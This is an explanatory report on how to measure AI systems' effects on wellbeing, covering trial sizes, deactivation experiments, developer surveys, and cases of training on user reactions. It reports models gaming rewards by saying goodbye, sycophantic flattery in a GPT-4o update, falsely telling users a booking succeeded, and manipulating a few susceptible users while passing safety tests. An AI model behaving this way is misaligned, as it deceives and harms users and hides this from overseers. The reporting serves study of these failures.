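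## How small an effect of an AI system can be detected

Even an accurate measure that nobody has manipulated shows only whether wellbeing changed. To find out whether an AI system caused the change, we need to know how people would have fared without the system. The effect also has to be large enough to distinguish from chance differences between people.

### Why a trend needs a comparison group

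In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The researchers do not attribute either change to the chatbot. Everyone in the study used it, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

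A comparison group of similar people who don't use a chatbot goes through the same holidays as the chatbot's users. Suppose the users' average life satisfaction falls from 6.5 to 6.3 over six months, while the comparison group's falls from 6.5 to 6.2. The chatbot then appears to have raised its users' satisfaction by 0.1 points, although their average went down.

The comparison works only if the groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, and random assignment is the best way to achieve that. Surveys that compare heavier and lighter users give conflicting results. According to Harvard Kennedy School, researchers led by Roy Perlis of Harvard Medical School found that American adults who used AI more had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and irritability. Anthropic's survey of Claude users, described below, found almost no link between amount of use and wellbeing. Neither result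 shows how AI use affects wellbeing. People who are already depressed may turn to AI more, which could explain the first result even if AI made no one depressed. In the second survey, harm to heavy users could be masked if people who were doing well to begin with used AI more.

Asking people what AI has done for them does not solve the problem. In MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026), 79% of 1,025 Americans said that AI had influenced their lives positively overall and about 4% said negatively, but none of them could observe how their lives would have gone without it. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues shows how such judgements can mislead. Among people who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o, those who followed its advice later showed a greater improvement in wellbeing than those who did not. The same pattern appeared in a comparison group who had only chatted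 about hobbies, so people who are ready to act on a chatbot's suggestions may do better regardless of what it suggests. Without that group, the difference could easily have been credited to the advice.

### Effects on people who do not use the system

Randomly assigning individuals to use an AI system or not shows only how the system affects them. If a chatbot helps a user write a better job application, the user may get a job that another applicant would otherwise have got. A trial that surveyed only its participants would miss the loss to an applicant outside the trial.

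Friendships raise the same problem. Suppose users start confiding in a chatbot instead of their friends. Each user feels 0.10 SD better, and two friends of each user feel 0.05 SD worse because they hear from the user less. The total change is zero, but researchers running a trial would measure a benefit. If some of the friends are in the comparison group, the measured benefit is even larger, because their loss lowers that group's average.

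Researchers can capture some of these effects by randomising whole schools or towns and surveying everyone in them, including non-users. This takes more people, because residents of one town resemble each other and so provide less independent information. The required number grows by a factor of

1 + (people surveyed per town − 1) × correlation between residents

With 100 people per town and a correlation of 0.02, the trial needs about three times as many people. It would still miss effects that spread across a whole country, such as changes in wages. Once nearly everyone uses AI, researchers will struggle to find towns without it.

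### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a trial has two groups of n people, and measure everything in SDs. By chance alone, the difference between the two averages varies with an SD of √(2/n), known as its standard error. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction, which happens 5% of the time when there is no true effect. They also want a good chance of finding an effect that exists, and the usual target is 80%, called 80% power. To reach it, the true effect d must be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, standard errors. Setting d equal to 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

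people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people. The table applies the formula to a life-satisfaction scale with an SD of 2 points.

| Average effect | Effect in points | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 0.2 | 1,570 |
| 0.01 SD | 0.02 | 157,000 |
| 0.0015 SD | 0.003 | about 7 million |

A well-funded university team could detect an effect of 0.10 SD. An effect of 0.01 SD would result if one user in 50 moved from a 6 to a 7, or if a tenth of users tried a new feature that raised their wellbeing by 0.10 SD. Across 100 million users, even this small effect is equivalent to two million people each gaining a point.

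The last row shows a rare harm. If a chatbot lowers life satisfaction by 3 points for one user in 1,000 and does not affect anyone else, the average falls by 0.003 points, or 0.0015 SD. On a service with 100 million users, 100,000 people would be much worse off, but a trial would need about 14 million people in total to detect the change in the average.

National surveys are far too small to detect any of these effects except the first. The smallest change that two yearly surveys of 2,000 people each, the OECD's minimum, can reliably detect is about 0.09 SD, or 0.18 points. With 5,000 people each, it is still 0.11 points.

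A small study that finds no effect may have missed one. *Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton thesis, analysed the conversations of 52 users of the companion app Replika over 21 days and found no correlation between what users preferred and their wellbeing. With 52 people, a true correlation of .3 would fail to reach significance about 40% of the time.

### Baselines, noisy answers and indirect measures

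Much of the variation in a final survey comes from differences that existed before the trial. If researchers also survey everyone at the start, they can subtract the part of each final answer that the first answer predicts. With a correlation of r between the two,

people per group = 15.7 × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

In Fang's trial, each extra point of loneliness at the start predicted 0.88 extra points at the end. If scores were about equally spread out both times, the correlation between them was roughly .88. Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD would then take about 350 people per group instead of 1,570.

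Noise has the opposite effect because it widens the spread of recorded answers, so the same improvement in people's lives is a smaller fraction of an SD. Correcting for this means dividing the required number of people by the reliability of the measure. If a system raises true life satisfaction by 0.10 of its own SD, and the question has a reliability of .67, the trial needs 1,570 ÷ 0.67, or about 2,340 people per group. Asking the same question at the start of the trial would reduce this to about 1,290, if people's true satisfaction is otherwise stable.

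Indirect measures require far more people. Suppose a score computed from someone's posts correlates with their wellbeing at .25, close to the best result that Jaidka and colleagues found for individuals. If the AI system changes the score only by changing wellbeing, the effect on the score is a quarter as large and the trial needs 16 times as many people, or about 25,000 per group. Automated scoring makes a trial of that size affordable. But if the system also changes how people write, the score will be biased as a measure of wellbeing, and a larger sample won't remove that bias.

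Researchers who expect a fifth of participants to drop out can recruit a quarter more people to maintain the trial's precision, but this does not remove bias if the people who drop out differ between the groups.

### Harms that averages hide

An average effect of zero can mean that a system affects nobody, or that it helps some people as much as it harms others. Averages are especially uninformative when only a few people are at risk, which may be true of emotional use of ChatGPT. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes this use as concentrated in a small group.

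The alternative of counting people whose answers fall sharply produces many false cases, because individual answers are noisy. If the typical error in one answer is a little over one point, as with the single life-satisfaction question, about 3% of people would appear to drop by 3 points or more between two surveys without any real change. Among a million users, there would be about 32,000 false cases in addition to the 1,000 people whom the system had actually harmed.

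Luettgau and colleagues checked for individual harm using short questionnaires on depression and anxiety. In every condition, roughly 6% to 8% of participants got noticeably worse over the two to three weeks, and the rates did not differ detectably between conditions. This is reassuring about common harms, but the hobby group was only one of nine conditions and would have had about 250 people if the conditions were equal in size. With a group that small, the trial could reliably detect only a large increase, from about 7% to about 12%. A filter also blocked potentially harmful advice. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received any, too few to learn much about the effects of such advice.

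The number of people a trial needs depends heavily on which outcome researchers count. Suppose a chatbot harms one user in 1,000. If the harm is worse symptoms on a questionnaire, and 7% of people would get worse anyway, the trial needs about a million people per group. If the harm is a much rarer outcome, such as a psychiatric emergency that would otherwise happen to one person in 1,000 during the trial, the trial needs about 23,500 per group.

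Knowing who is at risk helps even more. If all the harmed users belong to an identifiable 1% of users, one in ten of that subgroup loses 3 points, and the subgroup's average falls by 0.3 points, or 0.15 SD. Detecting this takes about 700 people per group instead of 7 million. However, researchers need to choose the subgroup in advance. If they test 20 subgroups afterwards, they should expect one significant result even when the system has no effect.

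Another approach is to look for harmful conversations directly, as Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) does with 1.5 million Claude conversations. This can find rare events that a survey would miss, but it does not show how the users fared afterwards.

### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can study how AI affects people who already use it by asking some of them to stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to abstain for two weeks and 319 for one day, and a browser extension blocked the main AI services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks.

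Loneliness fell by 0.099 baseline standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the other group. With a difference of that size, a random person from the two-week group would have about a 53% chance of being less lonely than a random person from the other. The other primary outcomes, emotional state and broader psychological wellbeing, did not change significantly.

Zhao and colleagues planned the study to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD. Repeated surveys made it more precise than that, but if its p-value of .028 is two-sided, the true effect could still plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.19 SD. A true effect of 0.10 SD would be statistically significant in only about 60% of trials with this precision, and significant estimates from such trials tend to overstate the effect.

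The participants' other answers make the result more believable. People in the two-week group saw others in person more often (0.18 SD), felt more supported, and worked about as many hours as the other group. Some described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues instead of consulting a chatbot. The study did not follow those relatives and colleagues, who may have enjoyed the company or been bothered by the questions, so the total effect on wellbeing could be larger or smaller than the effect on participants.

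In the two-week group, 85.9% of people completed the final survey of the abstention period, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group less than $6. Suppose abstaining had no effect, and the groups differed in loneliness only because some people who would have stayed for the larger bonus left the one-day group. Those people would need to have become about 0.73 SD less lonely than the others. That seems unlikely, and the estimates were similar when Zhao and colleagues weighted the data to allow for drop-out.

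The experiment supports a causal claim about stopping AI use for two weeks, among people willing to do so for money. Those who depend on AI most may have refused to take part. Participants also knew how long they had to abstain, so some may have reported what they thought the researchers expected. Having the comparison group abstain for a day should have reduced this. People who give up an assistant they are used to may also be affected differently from people who never had one.

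Two weeks after the experiment, the abstainers were still 0.16 SD less lonely. They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, by 0.18 SD each, though neither difference had been significant when the abstention ended. Only 442 people answered this last survey.

### Comparison with leaving social media

Zhao and colleagues borrowed their design from experiments that paid people to leave social media. In 2020 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported that giving up Facebook for four weeks raised Americans' wellbeing by about 0.09 SD. In larger experiments with more than 35,000 people before the 2020 US election, leaving for six weeks rather than one improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD for Facebook users and 0.041 SD for Instagram users.

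By the basic formula, detecting an effect of 0.060 SD takes about 4,400 people per group, and detecting one of 0.041 SD takes about 9,300. With the precision it had for loneliness, Zhao's trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.13 SD or larger. If giving up AI improved people's mood as much as giving up Facebook does, the trial would usually have missed it. The lack of a significant change in mood is therefore not evidence that AI is better for people than social media.

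Quitting Facebook entirely for weeks changed users' mood by less than a tenth of an SD, even though they had spent a lot of time on it. The difference in mood between users of two versions of the same chatbot will probably be even smaller, so developers should plan trials that can detect it.

### Trials that compare one use of a chatbot with another

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of nine conditions, combining three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice and a more engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal and open-ended). A trial like this can show that one version leaves people lonelier than another, but not whether any version is better than no chatbot.

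Some of its best-known findings are correlations rather than results of the random assignment. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, after adjustment for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to use it beyond the daily minimum, and people whose social lives were getting worse may have used it for longer. In Zhao's experiment, heavier daily users did not benefit more from stopping. We would expect this if amount of use were not the main cause, but a trial of that size could easily miss such a difference.

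In their main comparison of voice and text, Fang and colleagues found that voice users were slightly less lonely than text users who spent the same time chatting. But the version people were assigned affected how long they chatted, with averages of 6.2 minutes a day for the engaging voice and 4.4 for text. Someone who chats for five minutes by voice might have chatted for only three and a half by text. Comparing people with equal times therefore compares different kinds of people and loses part of the protection of random assignment.

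Follow-up was stronger in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, where about 95% of participants answered the later survey, with no sign that drop-out differed between groups. In that survey, the difference in wellbeing between the advice and hobby groups was −0.02 on a combined score, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04, so a large difference is unlikely. Participants whose chatbot had access to their personal details scored 0.05 higher than the rest. Because the researchers assigned access at random, they could attribute this small gain to it. But since everyone talked with GPT-4o, the trial cannot show whether 20 minutes with a chatbot is better than 20 minutes without one.

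Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 486 students at three American institutions to six weeks with Flourish, an AI wellbeing app, or to a waiting list. Random assignment makes it possible to attribute a difference between the groups to the app, but some of the difference may come from hope among students who got the app or disappointment among those who had to wait. With about 243 people per group and no baseline adjustment, the trial could reliably detect an effect of about 0.25 SD or more, which would be large for a general-purpose chatbot.

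### Anthropic's survey of its own users

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) links survey answers to records of how people used Claude. The company surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September. It asked about life satisfaction, relationships, how capable people felt and how well they knew their own minds. Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026) describes the results in detail.

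Time spent on Claude.ai, days of use and number of conversations had almost no relation to any of the four measures. The heaviest 5% and 1% of users did not score significantly lower either, but these groups were small. If the heaviest 1% means 1% of respondents, that group had about 22 people, and the survey could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.6 SD or more between them and everyone else.

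Deliberate use was more closely related to wellbeing. Anthropic asked whether people used AI on purpose, controlled how much they used it, sometimes opened it out of habit and could easily go a day without it. Scores for deliberate use correlated with self-knowledge at .36, relationships at .29, felt capability at .21 and life satisfaction at .17. The links with felt capability and life satisfaction weakened when Anthropic adjusted for some people's tendency to rate themselves highly on everything.

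The correlations do not show that using AI more deliberately would make anyone's life better. For example, someone with close friends may have less reason to open a chatbot out of habit. Europa Press' *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that AI use may affect wellbeing, wellbeing may affect AI use, or something else may affect both.

Felt capability was the only one of the four measures to change significantly over the six months. Among those who answered twice, it fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, and among 18- to 24-year-olds it fell by 0.27. Agreement fell most for the statement about continually gaining new knowledge and skills. These results do not establish that AI is eroding young people's confidence, although the greater sense of competence among Zhao's abstainers is consistent with that explanation. Changes in how much people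 used Claude did not explain the fall, and many young people start a new course or job in September, which can make anyone feel less capable. Anthropic had no comparison group of non-users over the same period and did not test anyone's actual skills.

Drop-out adds more uncertainty here than in any of the trials, because only 28% of the original group answered in September. The fall was measured in the same people at two times, so a change in who was answering did not cause it. But those who did not reply may have changed differently. If their felt capability rose by just 0.04 points on average, there was no fall across the whole group.

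*Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that outside experts also questioned the survey. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, said Anthropic could easily have used validated questionnaires instead of writing its own, and doubted that the results apply to other people. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, noted the conflict of interest but found the results plausible.

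A developer that studies its own users chooses the questions, the analysis and what to publish. Anthropic published an unwelcome result, but outsiders cannot tell what else it might have examined. Fang's trial had four co-authors from OpenAI, whose product the trial tested, but the team registered its plans in advance, which made it harder to pick favourable results afterwards.

Developers are also the only ones who can easily run trials large enough to detect an effect of 0.01 SD. Zhao and colleagues had to screen 7,900 people and install software in participants' browsers to compare two groups of about 300 people. A company with 100 million users could randomly assign 157,000 people to each of two versions of a chatbot, using about 0.3% of its users in total, though it would still have to persuade them to answer a survey.

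## What happened when systems were trained on users' reactions

Companies have already tuned products on the reactions of very large numbers of users. They optimized for approval, sentiment or engagement rather than a validated measure of wellbeing, so these cases are only an analogy for training on wellbeing scores. The analogy is close for a score that responds as quickly as a thumbs-up rating, such as the tone of a user's next message, and looser for a survey sent months later.

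### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it chose posts for the News Feed, the scrolling page where users spend most of their time. Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, described the aim in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* as getting users to connect more with people and consume less media in isolation. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as good for users' wellbeing, citing research that passively watching videos did people less good than interacting with others. He expected users to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

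Facebook also had a less public motive, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

Facebook measured success in points. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or message earned 30, with multipliers that depended on whether the people were friends, members of a group or strangers. Before multipliers, a holiday photo with 200 likes and 5 significant comments would earn 350 points, while a post that started an argument, with 20 likes and 40 significant comments, would earn 1,220. The angry emoji earned the same 5 points as the heart. Hostile comments apparently earned points too, since the leaked documents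 listed by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* include a later plan to stop counting bullying.

The change mostly met the company's own targets. Time on the platform fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests that August. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

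Publishers and political parties worked out what the new ranking rewarded and began exploiting it within months. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative. The head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". This is adversarial Goodhart, in which people with other goals exploit a measure.

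Facebook then found it hard to fix the formula. Its staff proposed removing a boost for posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares. In early tests on political and health information, this reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but would not launch it if it reduced meaningful social interactions too much. Facebook was now turning down a correction because of a score it had introduced to serve users' wellbeing.

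In its defence, the company said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, that it employed a team to limit the damage, and that partisan divisions had been growing long before Facebook existed.

Outside researchers can't see the ranking formula, but they have found changes that fit the internal account. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected posts from a sample of the pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. They conclude that the 2018 change greatly increased the political share of what these people could see by making non-political posts less visible. If 18 posts in 100 are political and half of the others disappear, the political share rises to 31% with no new political posts. Nieman Lab (2021) describes a 2019 report which found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such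 as abortion and guns.

Other studies are less conclusive about the cause. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) finds that engagement with news links fell until the end of 2017 and then rose until early 2020. The turning points coincide with changes to the ranking, but the data cannot separate the ranking's effect from that of outside events. In *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022) say the new ranking may have doubled shares of local Republican parties' posts relative to Democratic ones in early 2019. In Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, Reuning acknowledges that nobody can establish the cause without access to the algorithm. The article also reports that Meta, Facebook's parent company, called the finding "implausible".

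Facebook surveyed users about the quality of their feeds, and the outside studies counted posts, shares and clicks. Neither measured wellbeing, so it may have risen or fallen. The clearest lesson is that even if interacting with friends is good for people, rewarding a system for comments may not produce more of the kind of interaction that the research studied.

### Chatbots trained on sentiment and "Love" reactions

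Jaques, whose team had rewarded a drawing program for smiles, tried a similar approach with conversation a year later. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), she and other colleagues trained chatbots on recorded conversations. They computed rewards from what users had typed, including how positive their replies were, so users did not have to press a button. They also added a KL penalty to keep the chatbots close to ordinary dialogue. In live tests with people, the chatbots did better than those trained with earlier methods of learning from recorded data, but the researchers assessed the conversations, not how users fared afterwards.

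Meta has since trained on users' reactions at a much larger scale. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that people can leave on replies from the Meta AI chatbot. They chose it partly because people who gave Love reactions were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. About 1 reply in 1,000 gets a Love reaction. The team trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one, using a million examples, 100,000 of which had. They then trained versions of a Llama model on the reward model's score together with scores for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to the versions.

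| Version | Weight on Love score | Change in Love reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The stated margin of error, 19% to 37%, is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every message as independent, although one user may send many.

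The goodbyes were a way of gaming the reward. People tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In one example, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both retrained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When a user said their day was going badly, the reward model scored a reply that offered encouragement and a list of resources higher than one that ended by asking what was on their mind.

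However, goodbyes cannot explain most of the increase. Even if adding one doubled the chance of a heart, the extra 2% of replies containing "bye" would raise the number of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the remainder probably came from a general change of tone, since Han and colleagues describe the retrained versions as more positive and "bubbly". The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Developers can spot repeated goodbyes much more easily than they can tell whether a more cheerful tone is helping lonely people or only pleasing them.

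Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained on Love reactions, the reward model's average score correlated at .95 with the rate of Love reactions in live use. Few wellbeing measures have been tested this way, but an analyst choosing among versions needs a correlation across versions, not across people. The result shows only that the score predicts Love reactions. Han and colleagues also found the reward model poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores because users rarely respond to a refusal with a Love reaction.

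### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an invented example, the main signal takes 1 point off a flattering reply and each of three changes adds 0.4. Any two changes leave the reply with a net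 penalty, but all three give it a net reward of 0.2, so testing the changes one at a time would miss the problem.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed. The company thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour more agreeable replies. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

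The only warning before release came from some expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, its automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version liked it. Managers weighed the testers' concerns against these results and released the update, a decision the company later called wrong. It has since promised to block releases based on such concerns even when the metrics look good, and to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it uses feedback.

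### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Many people noticed the GPT-4o model's sycophancy within days. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied a failure that would be much harder to notice. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the best- and worst-rated ones.

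Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users their flight was booked, because they could not see the error and rated that answer higher. It also learned to encourage users to take drugs or steal when they wanted that encouragement.

Most real users would not reward such advice, so the researchers ran the drug and theft conversations again with only 2% of users susceptible. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and encouraged them, while continuing to advise everyone else properly. It did this even when the background did not describe them as gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original. A trial of wellbeing would also struggle to detect the harm, because if each susceptible user lost half an SD, average wellbeing would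 fall by 0.01 SD, which takes about 157,000 people per group to detect.

The obvious remedies did little or made the problem harder to see. Adding safety training data, even when it made up 75% of the total, barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. The researchers also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. That stopped the lies about bookings, but the first model then learned to talk users out of making a booking, for instance by remarking on the weather in New York.

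When Williams and colleagues let the trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. But a developer who read a chatbot's reasoning to check whether it was trying to improve people's lives could easily be reassured by a model doing the opposite.

These experiments used simulated users whose ratings were designed to be exploitable. The results therefore show what training can do if some people rate this way, but not how many people do. The researchers cite another 2024 study, by Wen and colleagues, that used real annotators. In that study, training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right.

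### Conversations that users rate highly and may regret

In Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that real users had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. Claude rated this potential in each conversation from none to severe. Confirming a user's belief that the government is plotting against them would count as severe.

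Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot could distort a user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 daily cases. Moderate and severe cases together occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software.

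The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average when the transcript suggested that a user had adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice, often because these users were already expressing regret. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then come back to say that it did not sound like their own words.

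The higher ratings do not prove that people prefer being disempowered. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated one in which the assistant was more careful. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The pattern held across topics, though, so a tendency to give more thumbs-up when talking about relationships does not fully explain it.

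Developers usually train on the scores of a reward model, also called a preference model, rather than directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected the reply the preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering replies among those selected changed little as the sets grew. This is better than the thumbs data would suggest, but optimising for the model's scores would not remove the behaviour either. The prompts were artificial, the program that judged the replies was inconsistent, and choosing from 32 replies optimises much less strongly than a full training run does.

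A randomised experiment gives stronger evidence that people can like a chatbot that harms their relationships. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026), participants talked to a chatbot about conflicts with other people. Those who talked with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship and more inclined to rely on the system, yet they rated its answers more highly. The harm falls partly on people outside the conversation, such as a friend who never gets an apology, so a developer who surveyed only users would miss it, however good the survey.

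### Would a slower measure fail in the same way?

Anderson and colleagues see such failures as a reason to change the target. They propose asking willing users how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation, first to evaluate systems and later, where the answers prove valid, to train them. Their example is someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether the person they like is losing interest. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may earn a thumbs-up each time, but over several weeks it can delay an honest look at the relationship, an effect that only a later measurement could capture.

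A system trained on such a measure would gain little from several of the failures above. Saying goodbye early does not raise anyone's life satisfaction a month later, and a traveller will eventually discover that there is no booking. Claude users who regretted a message gave low ratings, which suggests that people mark down bad advice once they have seen the result.

But people don't always recognize the harm. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs in Sharma's study went on believing them, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. A user who thinks Claude exposed a conspiracy might still report being grateful a month later. Waiting to ask helps when the consequences reveal a mistake, but it helps much less when the conversation has changed how the person interprets those consequences. Longer horizons also increase a system's incentive to change what people want,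 as an earlier section explained.

Delayed answers also provide very weak guidance about particular replies. If one style of reply improves wellbeing by 0.02 SD, a user who received it will report higher wellbeing than one who did not only about 50.6% of the time. Anderson and colleagues recognise that such feedback is sparse. To fill the gaps, they suggest scoring each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty, or training a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. Both methods would be practical, but they would put a fast proxy back into training, and the system could learn to satisfy it as Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye. Han and colleagues, whose reward model predicted hearts well, caution that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay, can be much harder to model.

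Comparing whole conversations by their later outcomes would avoid the fast proxy, but it requires the most resources and depends on training methods that worked poorly when Williams and colleagues tried them. They extended training from one or two exchanges to as many as ten and found no increase in harm. They attributed this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as the methods improve.

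A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards, whatever the grader measures. Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the o3 experiment described earlier. They taught each version of the model that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader would reward, though the repeat on Olmo 3 found no such effect. If a chatbot did learn this from a wellbeing survey, it would pursue a higher survey score even when that conflicted with the user's interests. A more valid survey would make such conflicts rarer, but the chatbot would have a reason to find the ones that remained.

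Anderson and colleagues also answer the objection that follow-up surveys are noisy and intrusive. They argue that the current alternative, optimising for engagement, also affects people's lives and that nobody audits it. That is a good reason to collect delayed measurements, but it does not show that training on them would be safe, and their paper proposes such training without testing it. A developer could test it by training one version of a chatbot on immediate ratings and another on follow-up answers, then comparing the two on a measure not used to train either, such as reports from users' friends.

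## Using the measures to audit, to gate releases or to train

A measure may be too easy to manipulate to be used for training but still be good enough to check a finished system. The table compares the five measures for these uses. Its effect sizes are for a randomised trial with 10,000 people per group, and they assume the system changes the score only by changing wellbeing.

| Measure | What it captures | Delay | Cost | Smallest effect it can show | Easiest way to raise it falsely | Most demanding use |
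|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Tone of people's language | Hours | Almost nothing per message | 0.16 SD | Get users to write more cheerfully | Audit, as a reason to look closer |
| Language-model ratings | What a transcript suggests about the user | Hours | Computing | 0.11–0.20 SD | Add phrases that the rater overrates | Release gate for specific harms |
| Life-satisfaction survey | A person's judgement of their life | Weeks to months | High, mostly for follow-up | 0.05 SD | Lower users' expectations | Release gate for major versions |
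| Experience sampling | Affect | One to two weeks | Highest | 0.04 SD | Prompt people only inside the app | Release gate for major versions |
| Passive sensing | Sleep, movement and other behaviour | Days | Low for device owners | 0.3 SD | Encourage whatever the sensors count | Audit, alongside surveys |

A trial of this size can reliably detect a difference of 0.04 SD in recorded scores. Noise raises the smallest detectable difference in wellbeing to about 0.05 SD for a single life-satisfaction question but hardly affects it for an average over many prompts. For an indirect measure, the smallest detectable difference is 0.04 SD divided by the measure's correlation with wellbeing. That correlation was at most about .25 for individuals' posts. Language-model ratings of the severity of users' problems correlated at .35 with the users' own ratings, and the best label for depression symptoms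 corresponds to a correlation of about .2. Location data from users of the mood-tracking app correspond to a correlation of about .12, if half of those users had symptoms.

Scoring a million people per group would lower the figure for posts to 0.016 SD, but it would not correct for a version that changes how people write.

Text scores are ready within hours because users have already written the text. Sensor data take several days because sleep and movement vary from day to day, and experience sampling needs a week or two of prompts. A life-satisfaction survey should come only after people's lives have had time to change. Most of the survey's cost comes from following up with people who don't reply, and experience sampling costs more because each person answers dozens of prompts.

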